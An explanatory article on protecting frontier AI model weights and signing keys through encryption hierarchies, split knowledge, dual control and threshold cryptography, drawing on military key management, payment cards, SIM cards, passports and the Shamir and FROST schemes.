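# Split custody and tiered access control for frontier model weights and signing keys

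## The things in custody: model weights, encryption keys and signing keys

Split custody divides control over something valuable so that no single person, site or organisation can use or release it alone. Tiered access control sorts people and machines into levels, each with its own permissions and rule about who may approve a request. Armies, banks and the issuers of internet certificates have long handled cryptographic keys in these ways, and AI companies have begun to do something similar with the weights of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

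A company cannot simply lock away the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time, because it earns its money by selling answers computed from them. Thousands of machines in several data centres have to load the weights and use them around the clock, without letting anyone steal them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, bases its analysis on two facts about frontier models. Their weights run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or stop, but they also have to stay online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. RAND concentrates on the weights partly because they are easier to guard than a model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training. Far more staff need to know the architecture, and an engineer could leave with it memorised.

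Most customers and most employees never need to read the weights in full. They send text in and get text back, which leaves room for narrow interfaces and strict rules around the file itself. Most such rules, however, were developed for objects that people could count. Someone who copies a file, unlike someone who steals a code book, leaves the original in place, so a count won't reveal the theft, and the copy works equally well. The main question about custody of weights is how much of the older practice still works for files that can be copied.

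A model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), each stored as a two-byte number, fills a file of 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes. If the company encrypts that file with AES-256, a standard cipher, the key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. This example assumes one key for the whole file, but real systems encrypt large files in pieces, and good practice limits how much data any one key covers.

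### Encrypting the file, then encrypting the key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the vocabulary here comes from NIST, the US standards agency, whose key-management guidance federal agencies follow and companies may adopt. A draft revision of that guidance, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), distinguishes keys at rest (in storage), in transit and in use, and these categories also suit weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on security practice that stored weights, including backups, be protected with strong encryption such as AES-256. For data in transit, it recommends version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic.

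The brief's encryption advice does not cover weights in use. Processors need the unencrypted weights to compute an answer, so a running copy of the model normally sits unencrypted in the memory of the machines that serve it. Some newer chips can block even a machine's operators from accessing that memory. They can also supply attestation, which is signed evidence of what hardware and software is running, before anyone sends them a key.

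Envelope encryption is the usual way to avoid giving the 32-byte key to every data centre. If every data centre held the key, the company would have to trust all of them equally, and withdrawing the key from one would mean re-encrypting 2 terabytes. In envelope encryption, a data key encrypts the weights, and a key-encrypting key encrypts the data key. The encrypted, or "wrapped", data key can be stored next to the encrypted weights, because the pair is useless without the key-encrypting key. A server that needs the model fetches both and sends the wrapped key to a key service, which checks the request, unwraps the data key and returns it over a protected connection. The server then decrypts the weights into memory.

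Barker and Barker work through a version with three layers. At the top is a key pair whose public half can only wrap and whose private half can unwrap. Applied to the example, the steps are:

- encrypted weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)
- wrapped data key = Wrap(key-encrypting key, data key)
- wrapped key-encrypting key = Wrap(top public key, key-encrypting key)

To read the weights from storage, the organisation follows the reverse order, starting with the top private key. Barker and Barker require the organisation to keep that key offline whenever the storage system is not protecting it, for example in a safe with dual access control.

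With this arrangement, each data centre can wrap the same data key with its own key-encrypting key, and replacing a key-encrypting key requires rewrapping only the 32-byte data key. Replacing a key-encrypting key does not protect against someone who already has the data key. In that case, the company must encrypt the weights again under a new data key, which protects only the copies the thief has not already taken.

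### What a signature proves

A signature lets other people check where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it, but it doesn't hide the file's contents. The signer keeps a signing key private and publishes a matching public key. To sign the 2-terabyte file, software computes a digest, a short string that in practice changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, and then applies the signing key to the digest. Anyone with the public key can recompute the digest and check the signature against it.

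A successful signature check shows that someone with access to the signing key signed exactly these bytes. It is no evidence that the model is safe, and it does not by itself identify the signer. To identify the signer, people rely on a certification authority, a trusted body that signs certificates linking a public key to a name.

A thief who steals a decryption key can read everything the company encrypts under it, before or after the theft, and announcing the theft does not undo the disclosure of the weights. A stolen signing key lets the thief forge signatures, but the owner can revoke it, so that anyone who checks signatures and knows of the revocation will reject new ones. The theft also casts doubt on the owner's earlier signatures, because they look the same as forged ones. Barker and Barker give the example of a signed message that arrives on day 1, before the key is stolen on day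 15. A recipient who has kept the message in their own possession since day 1 may still have confidence in it. Trusted timestamps can provide the same confidence.

Forged signatures can also expose the weights. Companies sign programs as well as models, and a server set up to run any program with a valid signature will run one that a thief signed with a stolen key. That server may have the unencrypted weights in memory.

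The two kinds of key also need opposite treatment in storage. Barker and Barker generally forbid archiving a private signing key and discourage backing it up, because a second copy weakens the claim that only the owner could have signed. They suggest having a spare key pair ready instead, though they allow exceptions, notably for certification authorities, whose public keys are slow to replace everywhere. A data key for stored files belongs in backup and then in an archive for as long as anyone may need the data. If every copy of the key is lost, the 2-terabyte encrypted file is unreadable, so deliberately destroying every copy is also a quick way to dispose of a large encrypted file. A company therefore wants several well-separated copies of the data key and, if it can manage, only one copy of the signing key.

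### Knowing half a secret and needing a second signature

Split knowledge means that no one person knows the whole secret. For example, two officers might each hold a random 32-byte string. Each bit of the data key is 0 where the two strings agree and 1 where they differ. An officer learns nothing about the key from her own string, because every possible key corresponds to exactly one string that her colleague could be holding.

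Cutting the key down the middle is not the same thing, and Barker and Barker rule it out. Their example is a 128-bit key made by joining two 64-bit pieces. Each holder would know half the key and would have only 2⁶⁴ possibilities left to try in place of 2¹²⁸, which a well-funded attacker could manage. The general form, in NIST's *split knowledge* glossary entry, divides a key into n shares so that k of them rebuild it and k − 1 reveal nothing except possibly its length. Cryptographers call this a threshold scheme. (Here k can be at most n; the glossary in the 2025 draft prints the inequality backwards.)

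Dual control, or two-party authorisation, means that an action needs two authorised people, whether or not either of them knows a secret. For example, when an engineer asks to copy the weights to a new data centre, the system does not start the copy until a second engineer approves, and neither engineer ever sees a key. NIST's *dual authorization* entry also requires each person to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so a colleague who approves a request he doesn't understand does not meet the definition. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same idea, which it calls quorum-based access, with two or more privileged administrators cooperating on critical tasks.

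Some industries use the terms "split knowledge" and "dual control" in overlapping ways. The PCI Security Standards Council's *dual control* entry, written for the payment-card industry, makes dividing knowledge of a key part of dual control whenever people handle the key by hand. The distinction matters because the two fail differently. Split knowledge stops protecting a key once the shares are combined, because whoever has the rebuilt key can then act alone. Dual control depends on the lock or program that enforces it, so an administrator who can rewrite the approval software can bypass the second person. A sensible design would use split knowledge to load a key into a device and dual control to govern how the device uses it.

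### Tiers, issuers and the device in the middle

Custody schemes usually have several tiers. An organisation keeps its master material at the central tier. In the example, this is the top private key and the signing key that the company uses to approve machines and programs. Systems at the regional tier, such as a data centre's key service with its own key-encrypting key, pass material on to the operational tier, where people and machines use it. Servers at the operational tier hold both the data key and the unencrypted weights.

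In an ordinary key hierarchy, losing a key at the bottom does the least damage, because one data key opens only one file among many. With model weights, that one file is what the whole hierarchy protects. A cluster at the operational tier therefore holds something as valuable as anything in the central safe, and many more people and programs can reach it.

Two more roles apply across the tiers. The issuing authority is whoever may create or approve a new credential, key or authorised copy. When a new data centre opens, for example, the issuing authority decides that its key device may join the system and receive a key-encrypting key for the model. Someone must then personalise the device, which means loading it with the keys and data that make it the data centre's own. The work of issuing internet certificates is divided in a related way between a registration authority, which confirms who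 the applicant is, and a certification authority, which signs the certificate. Giving one person both the issuing and personalising roles is risky, since that person could make an extra working device that nobody ordered.

The device is typically a hardware security module, or HSM, a tamper-resistant machine that uses keys without releasing them. A server sends it a wrapped data key or a digest to sign and gets back the unwrapped key or the signature. Sensors monitor voltage and temperature, and the module erases its secrets if somebody tries to break in. The US standard for such equipment has four levels. Level 1 requires only production-grade parts for physical protection. At level 3, secret keys may enter or leave only in encrypted form, over a trusted channel or under split knowledge. At level 4, penetrating the case from any direction should trigger immediate erasure.

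An HSM makes a key hard to steal, but it does much less to stop misuse. Someone with valid credentials can have it sign a malicious program without seeing the signing key, so the approval rules for using the module matter as much as its physical protection. An HSM also cannot protect weights the way it protects keys. The key-encrypting key can stay inside for its whole life, but the data key ordinarily has to come out, because HSMs are not built to process terabytes of data and the weights have to be stored where the processors can reach them.

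### Sixty-two billion to one

The file in the example is 62.5 billion times the size of its key. An ordinary network packet carries up to about 1,500 bytes, so the key fits in one packet, while the file needs more than 1.3 billion. A person could also write the key on a sticky note as 64 characters. Sending the file over a connection with no other traffic takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second.

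Encryption reduces what a company must guard from 2 terabytes to 32 bytes, which it can divide among officers or lock in a module. However, a leak of the key is almost impossible to spot in network traffic, and anyone who already has the encrypted file, for example from a lost backup, needs only the key to read it. A thief without the key has to take the unencrypted weights from machines that are running the model. That takes time and moves a lot of data, so a company that measures what leaves its servers has a chance of catching the theft. But a thief who accepts a less precise copy can store each weight in four bits, which cuts the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer time from 27 minutes to about seven.

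## Military cipher keys and issued cards: tiers, issuers and personalisers, 1960s to 2015

Navies faced a paper version of the problem of protecting model weights. For a hundred ships to read one encrypted broadcast, they all need the same key for that day, and a leak from any one ship exposes the messages sent to all of them. For much of the Cold War, the US Navy printed its keys as lists of daily settings, which couriers carried to the fleet. The armed forces have since moved most of this work onto computers, but they still expect people to sign for key material, count it and destroy it in front of a witness.

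### From the NSA to the radio room

The computerised version is the Electronic Key Management System (EKMS). The U.S. Navy's manual for the people who run it, *EKMS-1E* (2017), describes four tiers, and every unit in a lower tier belongs to a unit in the tier above.

Tier 0 is the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes the military's ciphers and breaks other countries'. It produces most of the keys and develops the equipment that uses them. According to NIST's *Tier 0 (central facility) (COMSEC)* glossary entry, this tier also keeps the central records for contractors and some civil agencies, distributes key material to US accounts worldwide, registers the non-military accounts and manages credentials for all of them. No higher tier checks the NSA, so any separation between its supply, issuing and record-keeping roles has to be internal.

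Tier 1 serves the Army, Navy and Air Force jointly from two main sites, Lackland Air Force Base in Texas and Fort Huachuca in Arizona. Staff there register accounts, record who holds which keys, and generate many of the shared keys that large radio nets use.

Tier 2 consists of individual accounts, such as those of a ship or base. Each has a six-digit number, a manager and usually a computer attached to a key processor, which generates and encrypts keys. An account can receive electronic keys from Tier 0, Tier 1 or another account. It can also generate some keys itself. The Navy requires the manager to report some of these upward and to keep only a local record of the others.

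People use the keys at Tier 3. A radio room, for example, receives a key on a handheld device called the Simple Key Loader, which an operator plugs into the cipher equipment. Radio rooms never receive electronic keys directly from Tier 0 or Tier 1. Every key must come through an account, so that a named manager records it and gets a signature from whoever takes it. NIST's *Tier 3 (COMSEC)* entry calls the people at this level hand-receipt holders.

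The account manager looks after the keys, but the controlling authority, the command responsible for the circuit, decides who belongs on it. The controlling authority also authorises the issue and destruction of the circuit's keys and assesses any reported loss. The commanding officer appoints the manager in writing, along with an alternate who shares the responsibility equally. Each account needs at least two administrators for its computer system. With two narrow exceptions, a unit may draw material from only one account, which makes it harder to lose track of a key between accounts.

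Most of a manager's work is bookkeeping. When a package arrives, someone inspects it for tampering, compares the contents with the enclosed transfer form, checks that printed material has all its pages, and reports the receipt. If no report arrives, the sender starts a trace. The manager then issues the material against signatures kept in a local custody file, and takes regular inventories that must agree with the central records. After a key expires, two people destroy it, record the destruction, and inspect the destruction device and what is left of the material.

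Navy commands with the right permission may also reproduce some key material. They must give each copy its own accounting data, record it and collect signatures for it as they would for an original, but this procedure accounts only for copies that people report.

The Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) succeeds EKMS. It lets managers order and receive keys over a network, with less reliance on couriers and older local equipment. The U.S. Army's *Communications Security Logistics Activity (CSLA)* page, archived in 2013, describes the NSA and the services as still developing KMI and planning the move to it, and in 2017 the Navy was running both EKMS and KMI accounts. Separately, public-key cryptography gives each device its own key pair. Two devices can then agree on a new key for each conversation, so an administrator can cut off a lost device without replacing a key shared by a whole fleet.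 The Navy has no controlling authority for public-key material and gives the equivalent duties to a "command authority".

### A custodian with a camera

John Walker worked under the paper version of these rules. He joined the Navy as a radioman in 1955 and rose to chief warrant officer (USNI News, 2014). He spied for the Soviet Union for 18 years and earned about $1 million from it, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2024). For part of that time he was a cryptographic custodian in Norfolk, Virginia, one of the people the Navy had chosen to guard the keys.

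Walker photographed the key lists and put them back. The KGB, the Soviet security service, also needed to know how the cipher machines worked, and helped him find out. One machine, the KL-7, scrambled each letter through a set of rotors, wheels with internal wiring that the US changed from time to time. According to Rijmenants (2014), a historian of cipher machines, FBI agents who searched Walker's house after his arrest found a KGB device for reading the rotor wiring. With the wiring, the technical details and the daily key lists, Soviet analysts could decrypt the messages their listening posts had recorded.

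Walker photographed the key lists and left them in place, so an inventory would have found every page, and he could destroy expired lists on schedule in front of a witness. Daily expiry meant that each setting decrypted only one day's traffic, but the Soviets had already recorded that traffic, so a key stolen weeks later still worked. Walker could also photograph the next month's list when it arrived. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that an eavesdropper whom users don't suspect is particularly dangerous, because they keep sending secrets over the broken system.

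The spying continued after Walker left active duty in the mid-1970s. The Week's *The quiet death of America's worst spy* describes his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist, taking over from him. Walker also recruited his brother and his son. His former wife eventually turned him in before any audit of key material had exposed him, and the FBI arrested him on 20 May 1985.

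In 2001 Major Laura Heath, a US Army officer, wrote a thesis on one of the systems John Walker had compromised, the broadcast that carried operational orders to ships at sea. In the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she asks why the system was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone". Much of the answer must be that a cleared man could be alone with the key lists long enough to photograph them.

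The Navy's remedy was two-person integrity. Nobody may be alone with the protected key material and, as in dual control, both people must be able to spot a wrong step. Safes for such material have two locks with different combinations, and no one may know both. In a reader's comment on Schneier (2005), a Navy veteran whose service overlapped the end of Walker's recalled that the rule came in after the arrest and became a "scheduling nightmare", because commands had to divide everybody into two groups. This is one man's recollection, but the burden he describes is to be expected, because a task that took one cleared sailor on each watch now took two.

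Two-person integrity makes keys harder to copy, which an inventory cannot do. Two people who collude can still defeat it, and Walker's case showed that a spy may recruit friends and family. But most of his partners worked elsewhere or after he had left, and under the new rule he would have needed one in the same vault, on the same watch, month after month.

### One key per card

Distributing secret keys is harder for a bank that issues payment cards than for a navy, because the bank gives millions of them to people it has never vetted, some of whom will lose their cards. If all the cards held the same key, a criminal who extracted it from one chip could imitate the rest. The designers of EMV, the chip-card standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, gave each card a different key and found a way for the bank to avoid storing any of these keys.

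A card scheme, such as Visa or Mastercard, runs a certification authority, and shop terminals carry the scheme's public keys. The scheme signs a certificate for the bank's public key and the bank signs the card's data, so a terminal can check that a card comes from a genuine issuer without contacting the bank.

The bank, as issuer, also creates secret master keys of its own in a hardware security module. It uses different ones for different jobs. The list in IBM's *EMV simplification services* includes a key for approving transactions and another for authenticating messages from the bank to the card. From the master key for transactions the bank computes each card's key as follows, where ‖ means joining two strings end to end:

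- X = card number ‖ sequence number
- Y = the last 16 digits of X
- card key = E(issuer master key, Y) ‖ E(issuer master key, Y′)

E is triple-DES, an older cipher that encrypts eight bytes at a time. Sixteen decimal digits, stored two to a byte, fill one block. Y′ is Y with every bit flipped, which supplies a second block, so the card key is 16 bytes long. The sequence number distinguishes cards that share an account number, according to AWS's *MacAlgorithmEmv* page. A replacement card can therefore keep its account number and still get a new key.

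EFTlab's *Cryptographic Calculator*, a testing tool for payment engineers, includes a worked example with the hexadecimal master key 0123456789ABCDEF0123456789ABCDEF, card number 43219876543210987 and sequence number 00.

- X = 4321987654321098700, which has 19 digits
- Y = 1987654321098700
- Y′ = E6789ABCDEF678FF
- card key = C8B507136D921FD0 ‖ 5864C81F79F2D30B

The calculator has adjusted the last bit of some bytes so that each byte contains an odd number of 1s, an old convention for catching errors. The three dropped digits come from the front of the card number, which identifies the issuer, so two cards from one bank still produce different values of Y. The two halves of the example master key are the same, which reduces triple-DES to the much weaker single DES, so no bank should use a key like it.

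Each payment then gets its own session key. The card keeps a two-byte counter of its transactions, and encrypts the counter under the card key:

- session key = E(card key, counter ‖ F0 ‖ 0000000000) ‖ E(card key, counter ‖ 0F ‖ 0000000000)

At the card's 37th transaction the counter is 0025 in hexadecimal, and the chip encrypts the blocks 0025F00000000000 and 00250F0000000000 to make a session key. It uses that key to compute a short code over the amount, the date and other details of the payment. The terminal sends the code to the bank along with the card number and the counter. Cryptomathic's *EMV Key Management*, a guide by a company that sells such systems, describes how the bank's authorisation system checks the code. The system encrypts the account number under the master key used at issue, which gives the same card key. It then derives the session key, recomputes the code and compares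 it with the one it received. IBM's mainframes offer making the master key, deriving a card key and deriving a session key as separate services, so a bank can restrict who may call each one.

Encryption cannot be reversed without the key, so a criminal who spends weeks in a laboratory extracting the key from one chip can forge payments only from that account, and only until the bank notices, blocks the card and posts a new one. Even if nobody notices, the card expires in a few years. A navy gets the same reassurance from counting its code books. This protection depends on each holder having a separate object with a different secret inside. Model weights cannot be divided this way, because every server needs the same numbers.

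A thief who stole the master key could derive the key of every card that depends on it, because the only other input is the card number, which every shop sees. For a bank with ten million cards, this would take twenty million encryptions, which an ordinary computer does in seconds. The bank would have to replace all of those cards, and in the meantime forged payments would look exactly like real ones. Derivation therefore limits the damage from the theft of a single card's key but concentrates the risk in a 16-byte master key, which the rest of the card industry's key custody exists to protect.

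### The personalisation bureau

Many banks send their cards to be made at a personalisation bureau, a factory that turns each blank chip card into one customer's card. EMVCo (2003), the body that maintains the EMV standard, divides the job into data preparation, a personalisation device and the card. Someone first assembles each customer's data and keys. The device then opens an encrypted session with a chip and loads that customer's record into it. The device can write to a blank chip only with keys derived from a separate personalisation master key, so stolen blanks are of little use without that master key.

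Cryptomathic notes that the parties can choose who generates and manages the keys. A bank can limit what the bureau learns by preparing the data itself and sending the bureau a file of card keys but not the issuer master key. Alternatively, it can hand over the master key and have the bureau derive the card keys. This is simpler to run, but the bureau can then make a working card for any of the bank's customers, even if the bank hasn't ordered one.

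Keys travel to the bureau in components. Suppose the bank generates three random 16-byte strings and combines them bit by bit into a transport key, like the two officers' strings in the earlier example of split knowledge. It seals each string in an envelope and sends it by a separate courier to a different custodian at the bureau. The custodians take turns typing their strings into the bureau's hardware security module, which combines them internally. The bank can then encrypt the issuer master key under the transport key and send it electronically. To check that the envelopes arrived intact and nobody mistyped, both sides encrypt a block of zeros under the transport key and compare the first six hexadecimal digits of the result. For the card key in the worked example, those digits are 0DA897. They reveal too little to help anyone find the key.

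Each payment brand had its own rules for card bureaus until 2013, when the PCI Security Standards Council replaced them with a single set, according to the council's page *What are the Card Production Logical and Physical Security Requirements?* Discover Global Network enforces the requirements by letting banks on its network choose any producer that complies, as its *Card Production Vendor Compliance* page explains. The council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Card Production Security Requirements* (2016) answers bureaus' questions about rules they found unclear, and those questions are a good guide to where custody is awkward in practice.

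When one bureau asked whether a key custodian could change roles, the council gave the example of a two-of-three threshold scheme. Someone who has ever held component A may never take over B or C, because that person may remember A. Unlike a physical key, a memorised component can't be handed back when a custodian changes jobs, so the bureau has to keep track of every component each custodian has ever known.

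A custodian who receives a key component must inspect the packaging, and if there is any sign of tampering, the bureau must treat the key as compromised. Each entry in the storage log must give the time, the custodians' names, the purpose and the serial number of the envelope. Every chip must have its own keys. Each transport key is used between only one pair of locations, so a bank that deals with two sites of the same bureau needs two. This prevents a thief at one site from reading what the bank sends to the other.

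The council's rules on copying keys are surprisingly strict for a commercial body. A bureau may keep a bank's keys at a second site, for subcontracted work or disaster recovery, only if it has a contract with that site and written permission from every affected bank. The master key of the bureau's own security module may not leave the approved site. Custodians must be the company's own employees.

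Staff who run daily production may not assess whether it complies with the rules, and the head of information security may not perform any activity that he or she has to approve. The production network must be physically separate from the office network, and customer data may be unencrypted only for as long as the work requires. The building rules come close to enforcing two-person integrity. Staff may not bring phones, bags or lunches into the high-security area, and the council prohibits toilets there unless local law requires them, because it wants no one to be alone and unobserved in any room. In answer to a bureau's question, the council said that clear curtains are acceptable but that an opaque one in a doorway counts as a door. The council also trains independent assessors to inspect the bureaus, though neither the rules nor the answers show how often bureaus break them.

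### Keys on the way to the phone company

SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network, follow the same pattern, except that the card maker often has to send the mobile operator a file of secret keys. Each SIM holds one such key, and the operator keeps a copy so that the network can recognise the card and encrypt its calls. The card maker often generates the keys while personalising the SIMs. Anyone who intercepts the file on its way to the operator gets the keys for the whole batch without touching a card.

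On 19 February 2015 the news site The Intercept, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ had targeted SIM card encryption keys in 2010 and 2011. The report focused on Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards. Gemalto's *Information regarding a report mentioning a hacking of SIM card encryption keys* (2015), published the next day, summarised the claim and noted that the apparent aim was to reach as many phones as possible, with Gemalto only the means.

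Gemalto's full reply followed on 25 February. Gemalto (2015) accepted that the operation had "probably happened". It had seen two sophisticated intrusions in the summer of 2010. One was an attempt to spy on the office network of a French site. In the other, attackers sent an operator fake emails that appeared to come from Gemalto and carried malicious code. But Gemalto denied that the attackers could have stolen keys on a massive scale, arguing that they had reached only its office networks and that the keys were on separate ones. It also had a secure system for sending keys to operators, in wide use by 2010, and the leaked documents recorded that the interception had failed against Pakistani networks, which used that system.

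Gemalto also gave details suggesting that keys were taken from other sources. It said it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali one that reportedly lost 300,000 keys, and that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges the agencies had counted came from SIM suppliers.

Gemalto had spent six days investigating its own conduct, with its reputation at stake, and the absence of traces in its inner networks is weak evidence that two of the best-resourced intelligence agencies in the world had not entered them. The point about Pakistan is stronger because it comes from the attackers' own account. Gemalto's claim that stolen keys would expose only second-generation (2G) phones was too confident. Third- and fourth-generation phones check that the network is genuine, which defeats a fake mast. But their session keys still come from the card's secret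 key and a random number that the network sends unencrypted. An eavesdropper who had the card's key, and the operator's secret value where there is one, could record a call and work out the session key.

In either version of events, the attackers targeted files of keys in transit between two organisations rather than the cards themselves. No SIM card went missing, so customers had no reason to ask for a new one. Gemalto pointed out that prepaid SIMs in the countries concerned lasted only three to six months, so the stolen keys would soon have become useless. Unlike revocation, an expiry date works even when nobody knows about the theft.

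### Signing a billion passports

Modern passports also have a chip, which carries the holder's details and a digital signature from the issuing state. The border control system checks the signature when a traveller arrives. The most important secret, the key that the state uses to sign, is not on the chip. More than 140 states and other bodies issue such passports, and more than a billion are in circulation, according to *ePassport Basics* by ICAO, the UN aviation agency that sets the standards for them.

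ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015) gives each state a two-level hierarchy. A single country signing authority is at the top, and its private key should stay offline in a highly protected facility. It signs certificates for document signers, the systems that sign the passports. Other countries' border systems get the authority's public key by a separate trusted route and use it to check the document signer's certificate, which is stored on the passport's chip. Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management* describes the last step, in which the signing service signs the applicant's data and personalisation staff load the data and signature onto the blank passport together, so the signing key stays away from the printer.

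ICAO recommends that a document signer use a private key for no more than three months and then erase it in a way auditors can confirm. The matching public key must stay valid for about ten more years, until the last passport it covers has expired. The country's own private key is used to sign for three to five years, and its public key stays valid for 13 to 15 years. Border systems therefore have to recognise three to five keys per country at any time, which ICAO gives as the reason for not replacing the country key more often.

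A country that issues four million passports a year, using one document signer at a time and a new key every three months, would sign a million passports with each key. If a thief took one of these keys, the state would revoke its certificate and a million genuine chips would stop passing the electronic check. Four signers working in parallel would cut that to 250,000, and ICAO suggests parallel signers to large issuers for this reason. Holders could still use their passports, since a failed check does not by itself make a passport invalid and an officer can still examine the booklet. Theft of the country key would be much worse, because the thief could certify their own document signer. ICAO accepts that this would cast doubt on every passport under that key.

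Once a state erases a document signer's key, nobody can steal it, but the signatures made with it remain valid for a decade. A company cannot protect model weights this way, because it has to keep them readable for as long as it sells the model.

The signature check cannot detect an exact copy of the data on another chip. To catch copies, many states put a second private key inside each chip. The chip uses this key to answer a challenge from the border system, but the key cannot be read out, so a copy lacks it and fails.

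## Splitting a secret among several holders, 1979 to 2026

A bank that sends a transport key to its card bureau as three components in separate envelopes needs all three to arrive. If a custodian loses one, the bank can make a new key, but the only key to an encrypted archive can't be replaced. Spare copies of each component would guard against loss but give a thief more chances to steal one. In 1979, the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented threshold schemes, in which any k of n holders can recover the secret and fewer than k learn nothing about it.

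Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, there must be a lock for every group of five that none of its members can open but every other scientist can. There are 462 possible groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist carries 252 keys, one for each group of five that he does not belong to.

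### A secret on a line

Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial curve instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The person who splits the secret, usually called the dealer, makes the secret the polynomial's constant term and picks the other coefficients at random. Each holder gets one point on the curve. Any k holders can combine their points to work out the polynomial and its value at zero, which is the secret.

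The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. Here is a 2-of-3 scheme with the prime 17 and the secret 13, in which the dealer has picked the slope 5 at random:

- f(x) = 13 + 5x (mod 17)
- holder 1 gets f(1) = 18, which leaves 1
- holder 2 gets f(2) = 23, which leaves 6
- holder 3 gets f(3) = 28, which leaves 11

Holders 1 and 2 find that the line rises by 5 in one step, so its value at zero is 1 − 5 = −4, which is the same as 13 when the numbers wrap round at 17. Holders 1 and 3 find a rise of 10 in two steps, which gives the same slope and answer.

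Holder 2 on her own knows only that the line passes through 6 at x = 2. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 3. If it were 1, the slope would be 11, because 1 + 22 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope, so her share gives her no reason to prefer one secret to another, however fast her computer is.

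For a 32-byte data key, the dealer would use a much larger prime, or cut the key into short blocks and share each block separately. Every share is about as long as the secret, so each holder of a key share stores only about 32 bytes, but splitting the 2-terabyte weights file the same way would leave each holder with about 2 terabytes.

Blakley's scheme uses geometry more directly. For k = 2, each holder gets a different line through one point in a plane, and one coordinate of that point is the secret. Any two holders can find the point because their lines cross there. A line takes more numbers to write down than a point whose x-coordinate is already known, and Shamir described Blakley's method as somewhat less efficient than his own.

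Shamir also pointed out that a scheme can give some holders more shares than others. In a scheme that needs three shares, a company could give its president three, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can then act alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and any three executives can act together. The dealer can add holders later without changing the existing shares, by computing another point on the same curve. Removing someone is harder, because it works only if the departing holder destroys the share.

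### The moment the key is whole

One of Shamir's examples was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives put magnetic cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and erases the key. He argued that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secret. This holds only between cheques, because the whole key is in the machine's memory while it signs. Someone who had tampered with the machine beforehand could keep a copy of the key and sign without any executive. The dealer also has the whole key at the start, before splitting it.

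A dishonest holder can also exploit the reconstruction. Holders 1 and 2 calculate the secret as twice the first share minus the second: 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, or 13. If holder 2 submits 7 instead of 6, the result is 12. Holder 1 then believes the secret is 12, while holder 2 can add 1 to get 13 and is the only one who knows the secret.

Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Each holder applies a share to the encrypted message, and someone combines the results. The ElGamal system, which most verifiable electronic elections use, relies on a set of numbers in which it is easy to raise a number to a power and infeasible to find out which power somebody used. An ElGamal message includes a number u, and whoever can compute uˢ, where s is the private key, can read it. Suppose s is the 13 of the example and the set has 17 members, so that u¹⁷ = 1:

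- holder 1 returns u¹
- holder 2 returns u⁶
- (u¹)² ÷ u⁶ = u⁻⁴ = u¹³

The two holders have decrypted the message without showing anyone their shares, and the number 13 has not appeared on any machine. (In a set of 17, anybody could find the powers by trial. Real ones have something like 2²⁵⁶ members.)

The holders can also create a split key without a dealer. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes how election trustees do this. In the basic method, each trustee picks a secret sᵢ and publishes Kᵢ = g to the power sᵢ, where g is a number they all share. The joint public key is the product of the Kᵢ, and the matching private key is the sum of the secrets, which nobody ever calculates.

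A dishonest trustee can take control of the joint key by waiting until two colleagues have published K₁ and K₂. He then chooses a private key s, computes K = gˢ, and publishes K ÷ (K₁ × K₂) as his contribution. The product of the three contributions is K, so he alone holds the joint private key. The usual fix is to require each trustee to prove that they know the secret behind their contribution, without revealing it. Benaloh and colleagues found that one of the few published designs for k-of-n elections was open to a version of this attack when most of the trustees were dishonest. Belenios, a voting system whose designers cited that work, had added its own check that prevents this attack.

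A company could keep its top private key this way, so that three officers jointly unwrap a key-encrypting key and the top key never exists in one place. This protects the top key well, but the unwrapped key-encrypting key is whole, as are the data key and the weights decrypted after it.

### Signing together with FROST

Signatures are harder to divide. For every signature, the signer has to mix the private key with a fresh random number, called a nonce, and anyone who learned the whole nonce could work out the key from the signature. The holders therefore have to split the nonce too. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a way to do it for Schnorr signatures, a common and fairly simple type. The k signers talk to a coordinator, who needs no secret:

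1. Each signer picks two random nonces, d and e, keeps them, and sends the coordinator g to the power d and g to the power e. These are commitments, which fix the nonces without revealing them.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments.
3. Each signer hashes the message, the list and a signer's number to get that signer's binding factor, b. From the list and the binding factors everyone can compute the same joint commitment, R, which is g to the power of all the (d + e × b) added together. Hashing R with the group's public key and the message gives a challenge, c.
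4. Each signer returns z = d + e × b + w × s × c. Here s is the signer's share and w is the weight for reconstruction, which in the example was 2 for holder 1 and −1 for holder 2.
5. The coordinator adds up the z values. The signature is R together with the total.

The weights make the last terms add up to the private key times c, so the total is what one person with the whole key would have produced. Anyone can check it by raising g to that total and comparing the result with R × Kᶜ, where K is the group's public key. This is the ordinary check for a Schnorr signature, so existing verification software works unchanged, and the person checking can't tell that a group signed.

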